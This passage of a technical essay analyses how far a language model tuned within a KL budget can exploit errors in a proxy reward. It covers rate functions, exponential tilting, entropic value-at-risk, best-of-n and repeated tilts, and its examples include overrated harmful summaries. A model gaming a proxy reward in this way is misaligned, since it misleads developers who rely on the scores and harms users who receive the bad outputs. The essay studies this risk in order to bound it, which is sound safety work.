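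Positive skewness is enough to make the variance too small to serve as the variance factor. When the average cubed deviation from the mean is positive, as it is when the largest errors are overestimates, the expression rises as soon as λ increases from 0. The variance can also be too small when the error is symmetric. Suppose the proxy and the truth are each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so the error is 1 for a wrongful pass, −1 for a wrongful fail and 0 otherwise. In *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions* (2025), Arbel and colleagues show that the variance factor exceeds the variance when the two mistakes are equally common and together affect fewer than a third of outputs. For a checker that makes each mistake 1 percent of the time, their exact formula gives a factor of 0.109, while the variance is 0.02. At K = 1, using the variance would give a bound of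 0.20, but the worst policy reaches 0.36. The valid bound is 0.47.

The variance does give the right answer when K is close to 0. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, studied how far a simulation's output can shift if its assumed probabilities are slightly wrong. His expansion, in the terms used here, is

largest excess error = √(2 · Var · K) + (κ₃ / (3 · Var)) · K + smaller terms,

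where Var is the variance of the error under the reference and κ₃ is the average cubed deviation. The expansion requires ψ to be finite near 0. For the four summaries at K = 0.286 the two terms are 0.72 and 0.13, and their sum matches the worst case of 0.84.

How small K must be depends on the skewness, κ₃/Var^1.5. The κ₃ term adds about 10 percent to the variance term when K is 0.18 divided by the skewness squared. The summaries have a skewness of 1.4, so the variance formula is accurate to 10 percent up to roughly 0.09 nats. The rare error has a skewness of 100, so its limit is about 0.00002 nats, and no useful tuning run stays that close to its reference. For the rare error at K = 1, Lam's two terms sum to 0.35, more than double the true value, so adding the κ₃ term does not make the formula accurate at ordinary budgets.

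### What could justify the assumption

Every language model technically satisfies the sub-Gaussian assumption. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its errors have a largest value, and bounded errors are always sub-Gaussian. But that largest value could be enormous. The bound σ√(2K) is useful only if σ² is small enough, and we can't establish that by mathematics alone.

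If the proxy and the true reward are both pass or fail, scored 0 or 1, the error always lies in [−1, 1] and Hoeffding's lemma applies without further assumptions. However, this scoring treats every failure as equally bad. A learned reward model has no such built-in range, since it usually ends in a linear layer whose output, as Mroueh notes, is unbounded.

The usual evidence for a small σ² is that reward scores look Gaussian. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model and found the scores approximately normal. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, sampled 5,000 scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a Gaussian. *BEACON* (2025), a paper on when to stop sampling responses, also reports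 roughly normal scores, although on some questions a few responses scored far below the rest.

All three measured r̂, but the bound depends on the tail of r̂ − r. Kwa and colleagues say that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not imply them. The scores could be light-tailed while the errors and the true rewards are both heavy-tailed, though they expect this to be unusual. It is less unusual for rare disasters. If the proxy gives a lethal summary the same score as a good one, the true reward has a long lower tail and the error has an equally long upper tail. The two cancel in r̂, so a histogram of scores would look ordinary. The low outliers in *BEACON* are weak evidence of this problem. If the reward model correctly scores some responses far below the rest, any equally bad response that it fails to score as low has a large positive error.

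Samples of this size can also miss rare errors. An error with probability 0.0001 has a 61 percent chance of never appearing in 5,000 responses. The estimated variance and any bound computed from it would then be zero.

Treating the two rewards separately is more defensible. An overestimate can be large because the proxy is unusually high or because the true reward is unusually low, so only the upper tail of r̂ and the lower tail of r matter. If those tails are sub-Gaussian with factors σ₁² and σ₂², then the error is sub-Gaussian with factor (σ₁ + σ₂)², however r̂ and r depend on each other. A developer can estimate σ₁ by scoring responses with the reward model. Estimating σ₂ requires evidence of how bad the reference policy's worst outputs are, from people or tests that can recognize them.

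Clipping the proxy deals only with σ₁. If the developer caps every score at 3, then e is at most 3 − r, which is still unlimited if r has no lower bound. The lethal summary scores 2, which is under the cap, so its error stays at 10,002. Kwa and colleagues are right that a bounded reward prevents the failure they call catastrophic Goodhart, in which a policy gains unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL and no true benefit. A cap removes the incentive to seek out absurdly overrated outputs, but it does not limit the harm from an output that the policy produces for some other reason.

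Clipping low scores can create error. Suppose the reward model correctly gives the lethal summary −10,000, and the developer, worried about unstable training, raises all scores below −5 to −5. The error on that summary goes from 0 to 9,995. The clipped scores look safer because they fit in a narrow range, but the variance factor of the error is now much larger.

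## The rate function: the exact exchange between KL and error

Even with the best variance factor, the bound on a rare error can be twice what any policy can reach. Using the whole curve ψ instead of a variance factor makes the bound exact.

Rearranging the change-of-measure inequality turns it into a statement about price. A tuned policy with excess error x must satisfy

K ≥ λx − ψ(λ)

for every λ ≥ 0. The largest of these lower limits is the rate function,

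ψ*(x) = sup over λ ≥ 0 of λx − ψ(λ),

which mathematicians call the Legendre transform of ψ. Any policy with excess error x therefore has a KL divergence of at least ψ*(x).

A developer usually knows the budget and wants the error. The condition K ≥ ψ*(x) holds exactly when x ≤ (K + ψ(λ))/λ for every λ above 0, so the largest excess error that a budget of K allows is

inf over λ > 0 of (K + ψ(λ))/λ.

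This is the inverse of ψ*. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves the inequality in this form and allows any upper bound on ψ to be used in place of ψ, which gives a looser result.

So far the argument shows only that no policy can do worse than the formula. Some policy must also do that badly, or the formula would overstate the risk. The reweighted policy π_λ meets the bound exactly at its own λ, so it remains to find a λ at which π_λ spends the whole budget. The KL divergence of π_λ from the reference is λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ). It starts at zero and grows continuously with λ, so it passes through every value up to its limit. For the four summaries the limit is log 20, or 3.0 nats, the cost of always writing the invented summary D. Budget beyond that buys nothing, because no summary has a larger error. (With some unbounded errors the KL of π_λ stops short of the budget, but other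 policies then come as close to the formula as one likes.)

| Excess error, four summaries | Least KL that buys it (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.265 |
| 1 | 0.393 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 3.00 |

The tuned policy in the running example used 0.286 nats of KL to reach an excess error of 0.80, 8 percent more than the minimum needed. That minimum is 0.39 nats for the first unit of excess error, another 0.94 for the second and another 1.67 for the third. *On the concentration properties of Interacting particle processes* (2011) shows that, in general, ψ* is convex and its inverse is concave. Doubling a KL budget therefore at most doubles the worst excess error.

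### How often the reference policy errs by luck

The rate function also limits how often large errors turn up in the reference policy's own output. Chernoff's bound states that

P₀(e − E₀e ≥ x) ≤ exp(−ψ*(x)).

Textbooks derive Chernoff's bound by applying Markov's inequality to exp(λe), but it also follows from the fact that a policy needs a KL divergence of at least ψ*(x) to raise its mean error by x. Suppose a policy samples from the reference and discards every response whose error is less than x above average. If the reference produces the remaining responses with probability s, each of them becomes 1/s times as likely, so the KL divergence is log(1/s). The policy's excess error is at least x, so log(1/s) is at least ψ*(x), which gives Chernoff's bound s ≤ exp(−ψ*(x)).

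The bound can be loose for a single response. The reference policy writes a summary with an error of 1 or more 20 percent of the time, but the bound allows 67 percent. The bound's exponent becomes more accurate when we average many responses. The log-MGF of a sum of n independent errors is nψ, so the probability that their average is at least x above the mean is at most exp(−nψ*(x)). By Cramér's theorem, −log of that probability, divided by n, converges to ψ*(x) as n grows. For the summaries and x = 1, this ratio is about 0.42 with 100 responses and 0.397 with 1,000, and its limit is 0.393.

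The least KL a policy needs to reach a given average error also determines how unlikely that average is in samples from the reference. For 1,000 reference responses to have an average error of 1, the sample must contain far more C's and D's than expected. By Sanov's theorem, the probability that n reference samples show the frequencies of some other policy π is roughly exp(−n · KL(π‖π₀)). Many different frequencies would produce an average of 1, and the most likely is the one with the least KL, which is ψ*(1). The probability of an average of 1 is therefore roughly exp(−n · ψ*(1)). Tuning can make a policy routinely produce an average that the reference would produce only by chance, and K measures how unlikely that would be. *A large deviation approach to some transportation cost inequalities* uses this correspondence to connect KL inequalities with the behavior of averages of independent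 samples.

### Three error distributions and their curves

If the error is Gaussian with variance σ², then ψ(λ) = λ²σ²/2 and

ψ*(x) = x²/(2σ²).

The inverse is σ√(2K), which was an upper bound for sub-Gaussian errors and here is the exact worst case.

The second example is an exponentially distributed error with mean 1, shifted down by 1 so that its average is zero. Large overestimates become e times rarer with each extra unit, whereas Gaussian tails thin out faster and faster. Here ψ(λ) = −λ − log(1 − λ), which is finite only for λ below 1. The supremum falls at λ = x/(1 + x), and substituting it gives

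ψ*(x) = x − log(1 + x).

Finally, suppose the error is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Then ψ*(x) is the binary KL divergence for a rise in probability from p to p + x, the same formula we applied earlier to the lethal summary.

| KL budget (nats) | Gaussian, σ = 1 | Centred exponential | All-or-nothing, p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.15 | 0.155 |
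| 3 | 2.45 | 4.75 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 12.61 | 1.00 |

The Gaussian curve keeps flattening, and at 10 nats one more nat adds only 0.22 to the worst error. The exponential curve starts out the same way because both errors have variance 1, but it soon becomes nearly straight, and at 10 nats one more nat still adds about 1.08. The sub-gamma bound for the exponential error is 14.5 at 10 nats, and the exact value is about an eighth lower.

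The error in the all-or-nothing column is at most 1, but its standard deviation is only 0.01, so at 1 nat the worst policy's average error is more than 15 standard deviations above the reference average. The worst policy's average error rises by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 per nat until K = log(1/p), here 9.2 nats. At or above that budget, a policy can make the error every time.

### Entropic value-at-risk

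Finance reached the same curve from a different problem. A bank that wants a single number for the risk of a portfolio can use value-at-risk, the loss that it exceeds with a probability of at most some small share s. That number ignores how bad the losses beyond it are. Conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst share s of outcomes, repairs this. Amir Ahmadi-Javid proposed a third measure in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012), the tightest upper bound on both that Chernoff's inequality can supply. For a loss Y it equals

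inf over t > 0 of (1/t) · log(E₀[exp(tY)]/s).

With the proxy error as Y and s = e^−K, the formula becomes E₀e plus the largest excess error within K nats. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, state directly that entropic value-at-risk is the highest average loss over all distributions within a fixed KL divergence of the original.

Every KL budget of K nats thus has a matching tail share, e^−K. One nat corresponds to the worst 37 percent of the reference's responses, 3 nats to the worst 5 percent, and 8 nats to the worst one in 3,000. Because entropic value-at-risk is never below conditional value-at-risk, some policy within the budget has an average error at least as high as the average over the matching share. One such policy samples only from that share. A developer who cannot estimate ψ can still look for these responses and judge how bad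 they are.

A KL limit is also weaker than the corresponding cap on the likelihood ratio. Conditional value-at-risk at tail share s is the worst average error when no output may become more than 1/s times as likely. For the four summaries, a cap of 1.33 limits the excess error to 0.33, while the KL budget with the same tail share, 0.286 nats, allows 0.84.

Entropic value-at-risk, a risk measure from finance, is "coherent", which means it satisfies four axioms. One of them is subadditivity: the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. Suppose the proxy adds a score for accuracy to a score for tone. A developer can bound the excess error of each score separately at the same K and add the two bounds. The total is valid however the errors depend on each other, but it may be pessimistic, because a single policy would have to be the worst for both scores at once to reach it. Ahmadi-Javid's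 paper also proves that two distributions with the same entropic value-at-risk at every level are identical, so the curve of worst error against budget, together with the reference average, determines the error distribution.

*Properties of the Entropic Risk Measure EVaR in Relation to Selected Distributions* (Mishura, Ralchenko and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for several distributions that previously required numerical search. Its exponential formula inverts x − log(1 + x) with the Lambert W function, the inverse of y ↦ ye^y, and reproduces the 12.61 in the table. The paper also covers the Poisson distribution, which suits errors that come as counts, such as the number of invented facts in a summary when each inflates the score by 1. With an average of one invented fact per summary, the variance is again 1, and the worst excess error is 1.72 at 1 nat and 7.17 at 10 nats. Both values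 lie between those for the Gaussian and the exponential.

### The worst case over a KL ball

Operations researchers meet the curve when they doubt their own probabilities. In distributionally robust optimization, a planner picks a decision whose cost depends on uncertain quantities, such as next month's demand, and guards against every distribution close to the estimated one. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure closeness by KL divergence. For a cost H and a radius η, they show that the worst average cost is

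inf over α > 0 of α log E₀[exp(H/α)] + αη.

Setting α = 1/λ, H = e and η = K gives the formula for the worst average error. The paper proves the formula for both discrete and continuous distributions, and shows that the worst average error is finite exactly when ψ is finite at some positive λ.

The planner knows the cost function but has to guess the radius, and Hu and Hong list the lack of practical guidance on choosing it as a limitation of the method. The AI developer can measure K and draw as many samples from the reference policy as needed, but doesn't know the cost function, which here is the error of each output.

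Hu and Hong also show that when the cost is convex in the decision, the planner can find the best decision and α together by solving one convex problem. This may be useful for training reward models. If a developer freezes all but the last linear layer, the error on each output is linear in that layer's weights. Choosing the weights that minimize the worst excess error within K nats would then be a convex problem, provided that the training outputs are sampled from the reference policy and labeled with true rewards. Ordinary reward-model training instead minimizes the error on comparisons, without accounting for a KL budget.

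Their results on events speak to rare disasters. A planner who wants the worst-case probability of a bad event to be as low as possible should simply make its probability under the original distribution as low as possible, because the worst case preserves the ranking (until it reaches 1, at η = log(1/p)). They also work out how rare an event must be at the start for its worst-case probability to stay below a chosen level. For a ceiling of 5 percent:

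| KL budget (nats) | Highest probability allowed under the reference |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 in 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 4 in 100 billion |

At 8 nats the same calculation gives about 10^−71. No test of a reference policy could establish a probability that small.

### Long responses as sums of independent tokens

Cramér's theorem concerns averages of many independent draws, and a long response consists of many tokens. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, build a theory of tuning on that analogy. They assume that the reference model is memoryless, meaning that it draws every token independently from one fixed distribution. They also assume that the reward is linear, meaning that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' bounded scores. They acknowledge that real language models may satisfy neither assumption.

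Under these assumptions the best policy within a KL budget is also memoryless, and the budget divides evenly over the tokens. For responses of m tokens and a budget of K = mδ, the problem reduces to finding the best token distribution within δ nats of the original. Yang and colleagues prove that the reward per token obeys a large deviation principle, a generalization of Cramér's theorem, both before and after tuning. Under the reference, the exponent for reaching a given reward per token is the least KL per token that a policy would need to reach it on average. After tuning, the exponent is a KL divergence from the tuned policy. Nearly all long responses from the tuned model therefore score close to the new average, so tuning shifts the whole distribution of scores instead of adding a few outliers.

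The same reasoning explains why best-of-n does so well in practice. Among e^K samples from the reference, an event of probability e^−K turns up about once, so the best sample reaches roughly the reward whose rate is K. The optimal policy with a KL limit of K has that same reward on average. Yang and colleagues prove that with n = e^K, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy, divided by m, goes to zero as responses lengthen. The total divergence may still grow, but more slowly than m. In their example with a three-token vocabulary, ten-token responses and the best of about three samples, the average token frequencies are very close to the optimal ones. With random distributions over more than 1,000 tokens, they found a divergence of at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. For vocabularies under ten tokens, it stayed below 0.5 nats. They conjecture, but do not prove, that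 the unusual outputs of best-of-n follow the same rate function.

Mroueh gives a version for finite n, without the memoryless assumption, for rewards between −M and M. With n = e^K, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the optimal policy is at most

√(2π) · Mλ · (e^(2Mλ) − 1) · e^(−K/2),

where λ is the strength of the exponential reweighting in the optimal policy. The last factor shrinks as the budget grows, which makes the result look like convergence. But a policy of this form has a KL of at most 2Mλ, so e^(2Mλ) is at least e^K, and the bound as a whole increases with K. It is informative only for small budgets.

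Yang and colleagues study the reward, but the argument applies equally to an error that adds up over tokens. With m tokens and a budget of K nats, the worst total error is m times the worst error of one token at K/m nats. Take the 24-token responses and 8-nat budget of Ziegler and colleagues, and suppose that each token contributes an independent centred exponential error. The budget is then a third of a nat per token, and the worst total is 5.2 standard deviations above average. A Gaussian error would reach 4.0, and a single exponential error for the whole response would reach 10.4. Spreading the exponential error over many independent tokens therefore removes most of its excess over the Gaussian worst case.

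That reassurance depends on the error accumulating in small independent pieces, and the errors that worry developers most do not accumulate that way. In a medical summary with a wrong dose, for example, one false number produces the whole error, and the tokens around it are chosen to fit. The all-or-nothing curve is the better model for errors of this kind, and lengthening the response does not flatten it.

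## Exponential tilting: the policy that attains the bound

Exponential tilting reweights the reference policy by exp(λe). The resulting policy, π_λ, reaches a given excess error with the least KL.

Differentiating ψ(λ) = log E₀[exp(λ(e − E₀e))] gives the average of e − E₀e with every output weighted by exp(λe). That is an average under π_λ, so

excess error of π_λ = ψ′(λ).

The log-likelihood ratio of an output under π_λ is λ(e − E₀e) − ψ(λ). Averaging it under π_λ gives

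K of π_λ = λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ).

Putting this K into the bound (K + ψ(λ))/λ returns ψ′(λ), which is the excess error itself. Every other policy with the same K has some slack and so a smaller excess error. For the four summaries:

| λ | A | B | C | D | Excess error | K | Error per extra nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 1.6 |
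| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.64 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 2.82 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 0.2 |

The last column is 1/λ. A small increase in λ raises K by λ times as much as it raises the excess error, so λ is the number of additional nats needed per additional unit of excess error.

The worst policy's error distribution depends on the reference policy's. *What's in a ball?* (2015) notes that under a KL limit, the worst case of a normal distribution is still normal and that of an exponential distribution is still exponential. A Gaussian error keeps its spread, and its mean rises by λσ², which is about 4σ at 8 nats. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the corresponding closed form for any linear loss with a Gaussian reference. For an exponential error, the mean rises from 1 to 1/(1 − λ), which is about 11.4 at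 8 nats. The spread is just as large, so the worst policy produces both small errors and very large ones.

### Budgets that no tilt can spend

For the four summaries, the KL divergence of the tilted policies from the reference has a limit of log 20 nats, where the policy always chooses D. In general, if the largest error has probability p under the reference, the limit is log(1/p). If several outputs share that error, the limiting policy chooses among them in proportion to their reference probabilities.

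Unbounded errors can cause a different problem by limiting the KL that tilted policies can reach. Suppose the error x has a reference density proportional to exp(−x)/x³ for x ≥ 1. Then ψ(λ) is finite for λ ≤ 1 and infinite for λ > 1. At λ = 1 the exponential factors cancel, so the error under π₁ has density 2/x³ and mean 2. The reference mean is 1.354, so the excess error of π₁ is 0.646. Its KL is 0.483 nats, the largest of any tilted policy.

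For budgets above 0.483 nats, the bound is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals K + 0.163. No policy reaches it, but some come arbitrarily close. At a budget of 1 nat, the bound is 1.163. A policy that draws about one response in 390 from the part of π₁ with errors above 100, and the rest from all of π₁, has a KL of 1 nat and an excess error of 1.157. Raising the threshold beyond 100 closes the rest of the gap. The reference policy produces errors above 100 less than once in 10⁴⁸ responses.

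Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, call such cases pathological and solve them separately from the regular ones, where the worst distribution is a tilt. *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (2015) shows that in many situations, including KL limits, a worst distribution exists either for every budget or only up to a critical one. Past the critical budget, the nearly worst distributions cluster around a single function. In the example that function is π₁, so a reviewer who read a few dozen responses from a nearly worst policy would probably see nothing beyond what π₁ produces. The extra proxy error gained past the critical budget comes entirely from a tiny share of absurd outputs.

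### Tilting toward the proxy

Training maximizes r̂, not e. The policy that maximizes average proxy reward minus β · KL is

π₀ · exp(λr̂) / E₀[exp(λr̂)], with λ = 1/β.

Yang and colleagues prove that a policy of this form is also the unique optimum for a fixed KL budget. Since r̂ = r + e, the weight exp(λr̂) is exp(λr) · exp(λe). A unit of error therefore raises an output's weight by the same factor as a unit of true reward.

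The error it picks up has an exact formula. For any tuned policy E_π[e] = E₀[w · e], and the average of w under the reference is 1, so the excess error is the covariance of e and w under the reference. For the policy tilted toward the proxy,

excess error = Cov₀(e, exp(λr̂) / E₀[exp(λr̂)]).

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the change in any second reward when training optimizes a first one. Taking e as the second reward gives the formula above. The formula uses only outputs from the reference policy, so a developer with true rewards for those outputs can forecast the error before training.

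When λ is small, the excess error is close to λ · Cov₀(e, r̂), and the true gain is close to λ · Cov₀(r, r̂). For the four summaries, these covariances are 0.45 and −0.16, so optimizing this proxy lowers the true reward from the start.

| Policy, four summaries | K | Proxy gain | Excess error | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned policy in the running example | 0.286 | 0.35 | 0.80 | −0.45 |
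| Exact tilt toward the proxy | 0.286 | 0.40 | 0.76 | −0.36 |
| Exact tilt toward the error | 0.286 | 0.37 | 0.84 | −0.47 |

The exact optimizer raises the proxy more than the tuned policy does but picks up less error. Imperfect training can produce any policy within the KL budget, including one closer to the worst case. Yang and colleagues show that if such a policy's average proxy reward is within ε of the best possible, its KL divergence from the exact tilt is at most λε. The proof repeats the slack calculation from the change-of-measure inequality, with r̂ in place of e.

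### The Jeffreys identity

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also give the reward gain itself in closed form. If a policy exactly maximizes reward minus β · KL, then

reward gain = β · (KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π)).

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The identity follows from the log-likelihood ratio, log w = r̂/β − log Z, where Z = E₀[exp(r̂/β)] does not depend on the output. The average of log w under π is KL(π‖π₀), and its average under π₀ is −KL(π₀‖π). Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z, so the sum of the two divergences equals the proxy gain divided by β. For the four summaries at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.138 and 0.140, and the proxy gain is 0.279.

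The same argument works for a tilt toward the error, where the reverse KL, KL(π₀‖π_λ), equals ψ(λ). The Jeffreys identity for the error therefore gives the attained bound (K + ψ(λ))/λ.

Reward gains grow like √K when the reward is Gaussian, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far in saying that their identity disproves the belief in √K growth. If the reward has variance σ², both divergences equal λ²σ²/2, and the identity gives a gain of λσ², which is σ√(2K). The square root enters through β, which has to fall as the budget K rises. Gains for other reward distributions follow other curves, so the identity does show that the square root is not universal.

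Learning theory has an identity of the same form. The Gibbs algorithm picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to a prior times exp(−γ · training loss). Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, prove that its expected generalization error, the average gap between loss on the whole population and loss on the training data, is

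(symmetrized KL information between data and hypothesis) / γ.

This information is the Jeffreys divergence between the joint distribution of data and hypothesis and the product of their marginals. The result assumes only that the loss is non-negative, so the examples need not be independent. Training loss is the proxy here, and the identity gives its error exactly because averaging training loss over data independent of the hypothesis gives the population loss. No such averaging turns a proxy reward into the true reward, so for a tuned language model the Jeffreys identity gives only the proxy gain, not the proxy's error.

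### A Gaussian example at 8 nats

Suppose r and e are independent under the reference policy, each Gaussian with variance 1, so r̂ = r + e has variance σ² = 2. Tilting toward r̂ with strength λ raises the mean of r̂ by 2λ and the means of r and e by λ each. The KL is λ²σ²/2 = λ². With a KL budget of K = 8, λ is 2.83, and the proxy gain of 5.66 consists of a true gain of 2.83 and an excess error of 2.83.

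The worst-case bound is σ√(2K) with σ = 1, which is 4. The developer can therefore certify a true gain of at least 5.66 − 4 = 1.66, against an actual gain of 2.83. The bound allows for a policy that spends all 8 nats on the error, but that policy would have a proxy gain of only 4. A developer who knew the joint distribution of r and e could use this. If the proxy gain is g, no policy within K nats has an excess error above

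(g + √(4K − g²)) / 2.

At g = 5.66 the square root is zero and the formula gives 2.83, the exact answer. At g = 5 it gives 3.82, only slightly better than 4, so the extra knowledge helps only when training comes close to the optimum.

In their account of reward hacking, Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula for how much true reward a developer loses by tilting toward the proxy instead of the true reward, and conclude that the loss grows as the penalty coefficient shrinks. In the Gaussian example there is no such loss at any coefficient. Tilting toward the true reward with strength 2.83 gives a true gain of 2.83, the same as tilting toward the proxy, but with a KL of 4 nats instead of 8. Comparing policies at the same KL is fairer, and then tilting toward the proxy does lose true reward, because tilting toward the true reward with a KL of 8 nats would gain 4.

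Averaging reward models reduces that loss. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, for bounded rewards, the true reward after tuning on the average of n models approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. If n models have independent errors with the same distribution under the reference, the worst excess error of their average at K nats equals that of one model at K/n nats. With four models in the Gaussian example, the bound falls from 4 to 2, the certified gain rises from 1.66 to 2.47, and the actual gain rises from 2.83 to 3.58. But the 1/√n theorem assumes that the models' scores are right on average for every output. If all the models miss the same invented dose, averaging them does not remove that error.

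### When the true reward falls

Independence is a generous assumption. The error is r̂ − r, so any drop in quality that the proxy misses raises the error by the same amount, which makes r and e negatively correlated. Let r and e be jointly Gaussian with standard deviations σ_r and σ_e and correlation ρ. Tilting toward the proxy changes the true reward by

λ · Cov₀(r, r̂) = λ · (σ_r² + ρσ_rσ_e).

This is negative, so the true reward falls, when ρ is below −σ_r/σ_e. Since ρ cannot go below −1, the true reward can fall only if the errors are more spread out than the true reward (σ_e > σ_r). The table uses K = 8 and σ_r = 1.

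| σ_e | ρ | Proxy gain | Excess error | True gain | Worst-case bound | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 4 | 1.66 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.9 | 1.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 4 | −2.21 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 0.00 | 8 | −1.07 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 5.66 | 7.07 | −1.41 | 8 | −2.34 |

A developer who could see only proxy scores could not distinguish the top and bottom rows. In both, the scores are Gaussian with variance 2, and training raises their mean by 5.66 at 8 nats. But true reward rises by 2.83 in one row and falls by 1.41 in the other. To distinguish them, the developer would need true rewards for reference outputs.

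In the Gaussian case, the expected true reward changes linearly with λ, so it cannot rise and then fall. For other distributions, its rate of change is the covariance of r and r̂ under the current tilted policy, which can change sign as λ grows. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the point where further optimization starts to lower the true reward the hacking threshold. For soft best-of-n sampling, described below, they locate it where this covariance is zero.

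They also state a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point along the path, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. This is too broad. Suppose the policy is tilted toward the proxy score's percentile, and the true reward is 1 for responses between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and 0 for the rest. The average true reward starts at 0.09, rises to 0.70 at 2.2 nats, falls to 0.10 at 5.9 nats and climbs to nearly 1 at 10.5 nats. For tilting and for best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises. That condition is plausible for many proxies, but a developer who sees the true reward fall cannot be sure that it will keep falling, or that a rise will last.

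### Best-of-n as an approximate tilt

Nobody can sample from the exact tilt of a real language model. Khalaf and colleagues point out that choosing a single token would require a sum over every possible continuation. Best-of-n avoids the sum because it needs only samples from the reference policy and their proxy scores.

Suppose that no two responses tie, and let u be a response's percentile in the reference's proxy scores, from 0 to 1. The best of n responses has percentile u with density nu^(n−1), so w = nu^(n−1). The average of log u for the winning response is −1/n, and therefore

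K = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.62 nats for n = 100, and a budget of 8 nats corresponds to about 8,100 samples. The formula does not depend on the reward's distribution because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores.

Mroueh proves that the formula is in general an upper limit on the KL, though several earlier papers treated it as exact. The proof maps the scores to exponentially distributed variables, for which the KL is easy to compute, and then maps them back. When scores tie, mapping back loses information, which can only lower a KL divergence. Best-of-4 on the four summaries, with ties broken at random, has a KL of 0.39, well under the formula's 0.64. Using the formula in the bound on excess error therefore gives a valid but possibly loose guarantee.

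Best-of-n has a proxy gain of 0.43 there, while the exact tilt gains 0.47 at the same KL. In the Gaussian example, the best of 8,100 responses gains about 5.4 and the exact tilt 5.66. Monteiro Paes and colleagues likewise find best-of-n close to the optimum in experiments on two language-model tasks. Best-of-n is also safer than the tilt in one respect, since it makes no response more than n times as likely, however high its score.

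Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, caution that with finitely many samples best-of-n need not approximate the tilt, and they review variants that come closer. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λr̂). For fixed λ, the KL of the exact tilt from this policy shrinks like 1/n. They also treat temperature as a tilt, since raising the reference probabilities to a power α and rescaling them is the same as tilting with log π₀ as the reward and strength α − 1. Squaring the probabilities of the four summaries and rescaling them uses 0.10 nats of KL and lowers the average error by 0.16, because the overrated summaries are also the rarer ones. A developer who changes the temperature after training has to count that KL as well.

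Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, in which the number of samples is one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL is within 0.007 nats of the KL of the exact tilt with the same average score. They argue that assuming uniform scores loses little generality, since a developer can convert any scores to percentiles. However, best-of-Poisson is then nearly optimal for the average percentile instead of the average original score, and a response that scores far above all others counts for hardly more than the runner-up. That may be an advantage when the proxy's highest scores are the least trustworthy.

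### Small steps from a moving reference

Suppose that training resets the reference after every stage, and that each stage tilts the latest policy exactly, with strength η. The exponents add, so after t stages

π_t ∝ π₀ · exp(tη · r̂).

Applying the same tilt t times, each with strength η, gives a single tilt of strength tη from the original model. In the Gaussian case, a tilt leaves the variance unchanged, and its KL is proportional to the square of its strength. Ten steps of 0.1 nats each therefore end 10² × 0.1 = 10 nats from the original model, whereas adding up the KLs of the steps would give 1 nat.

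With r and e independent and of variance 1, the ten steps produce an excess error of 3.16. This exceeds the bound of 1.41 computed from 1 nat but is within the bound of 4.47 computed from the correct 10 nats.

Errors with heavier tails compound much faster. An exponentially distributed error stays exponential after each tilt toward higher error, and each step of 0.1 nats multiplies its mean by 1.52. After ten steps, the mean is 64 times larger. The final policy is 59 nats from the original and has an excess error of 63, whereas no policy within 1 nat of the original can have an excess error above 2.15.

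Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why developers would want to reset the reference anyway. They measure a model's coverage by the average number of samples needed to see a top-scoring response, so lower is better. They construct a case where the original model needs at most six, but ordinary policy-gradient training pushes the probability of the best response close to zero while the average reward is still rising. Recovery can take exponentially many steps, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty toward the original model. The penalty has to be weak enough to let the policy reach a high reward, and a penalty that weak does little to prevent the loss of the best response, because losing it may add little KL. For example, if the reference gives the best responses a probability of 1/6, a policy that never produces them and is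 otherwise unchanged has a KL of log(6/5), or 0.18 nats.

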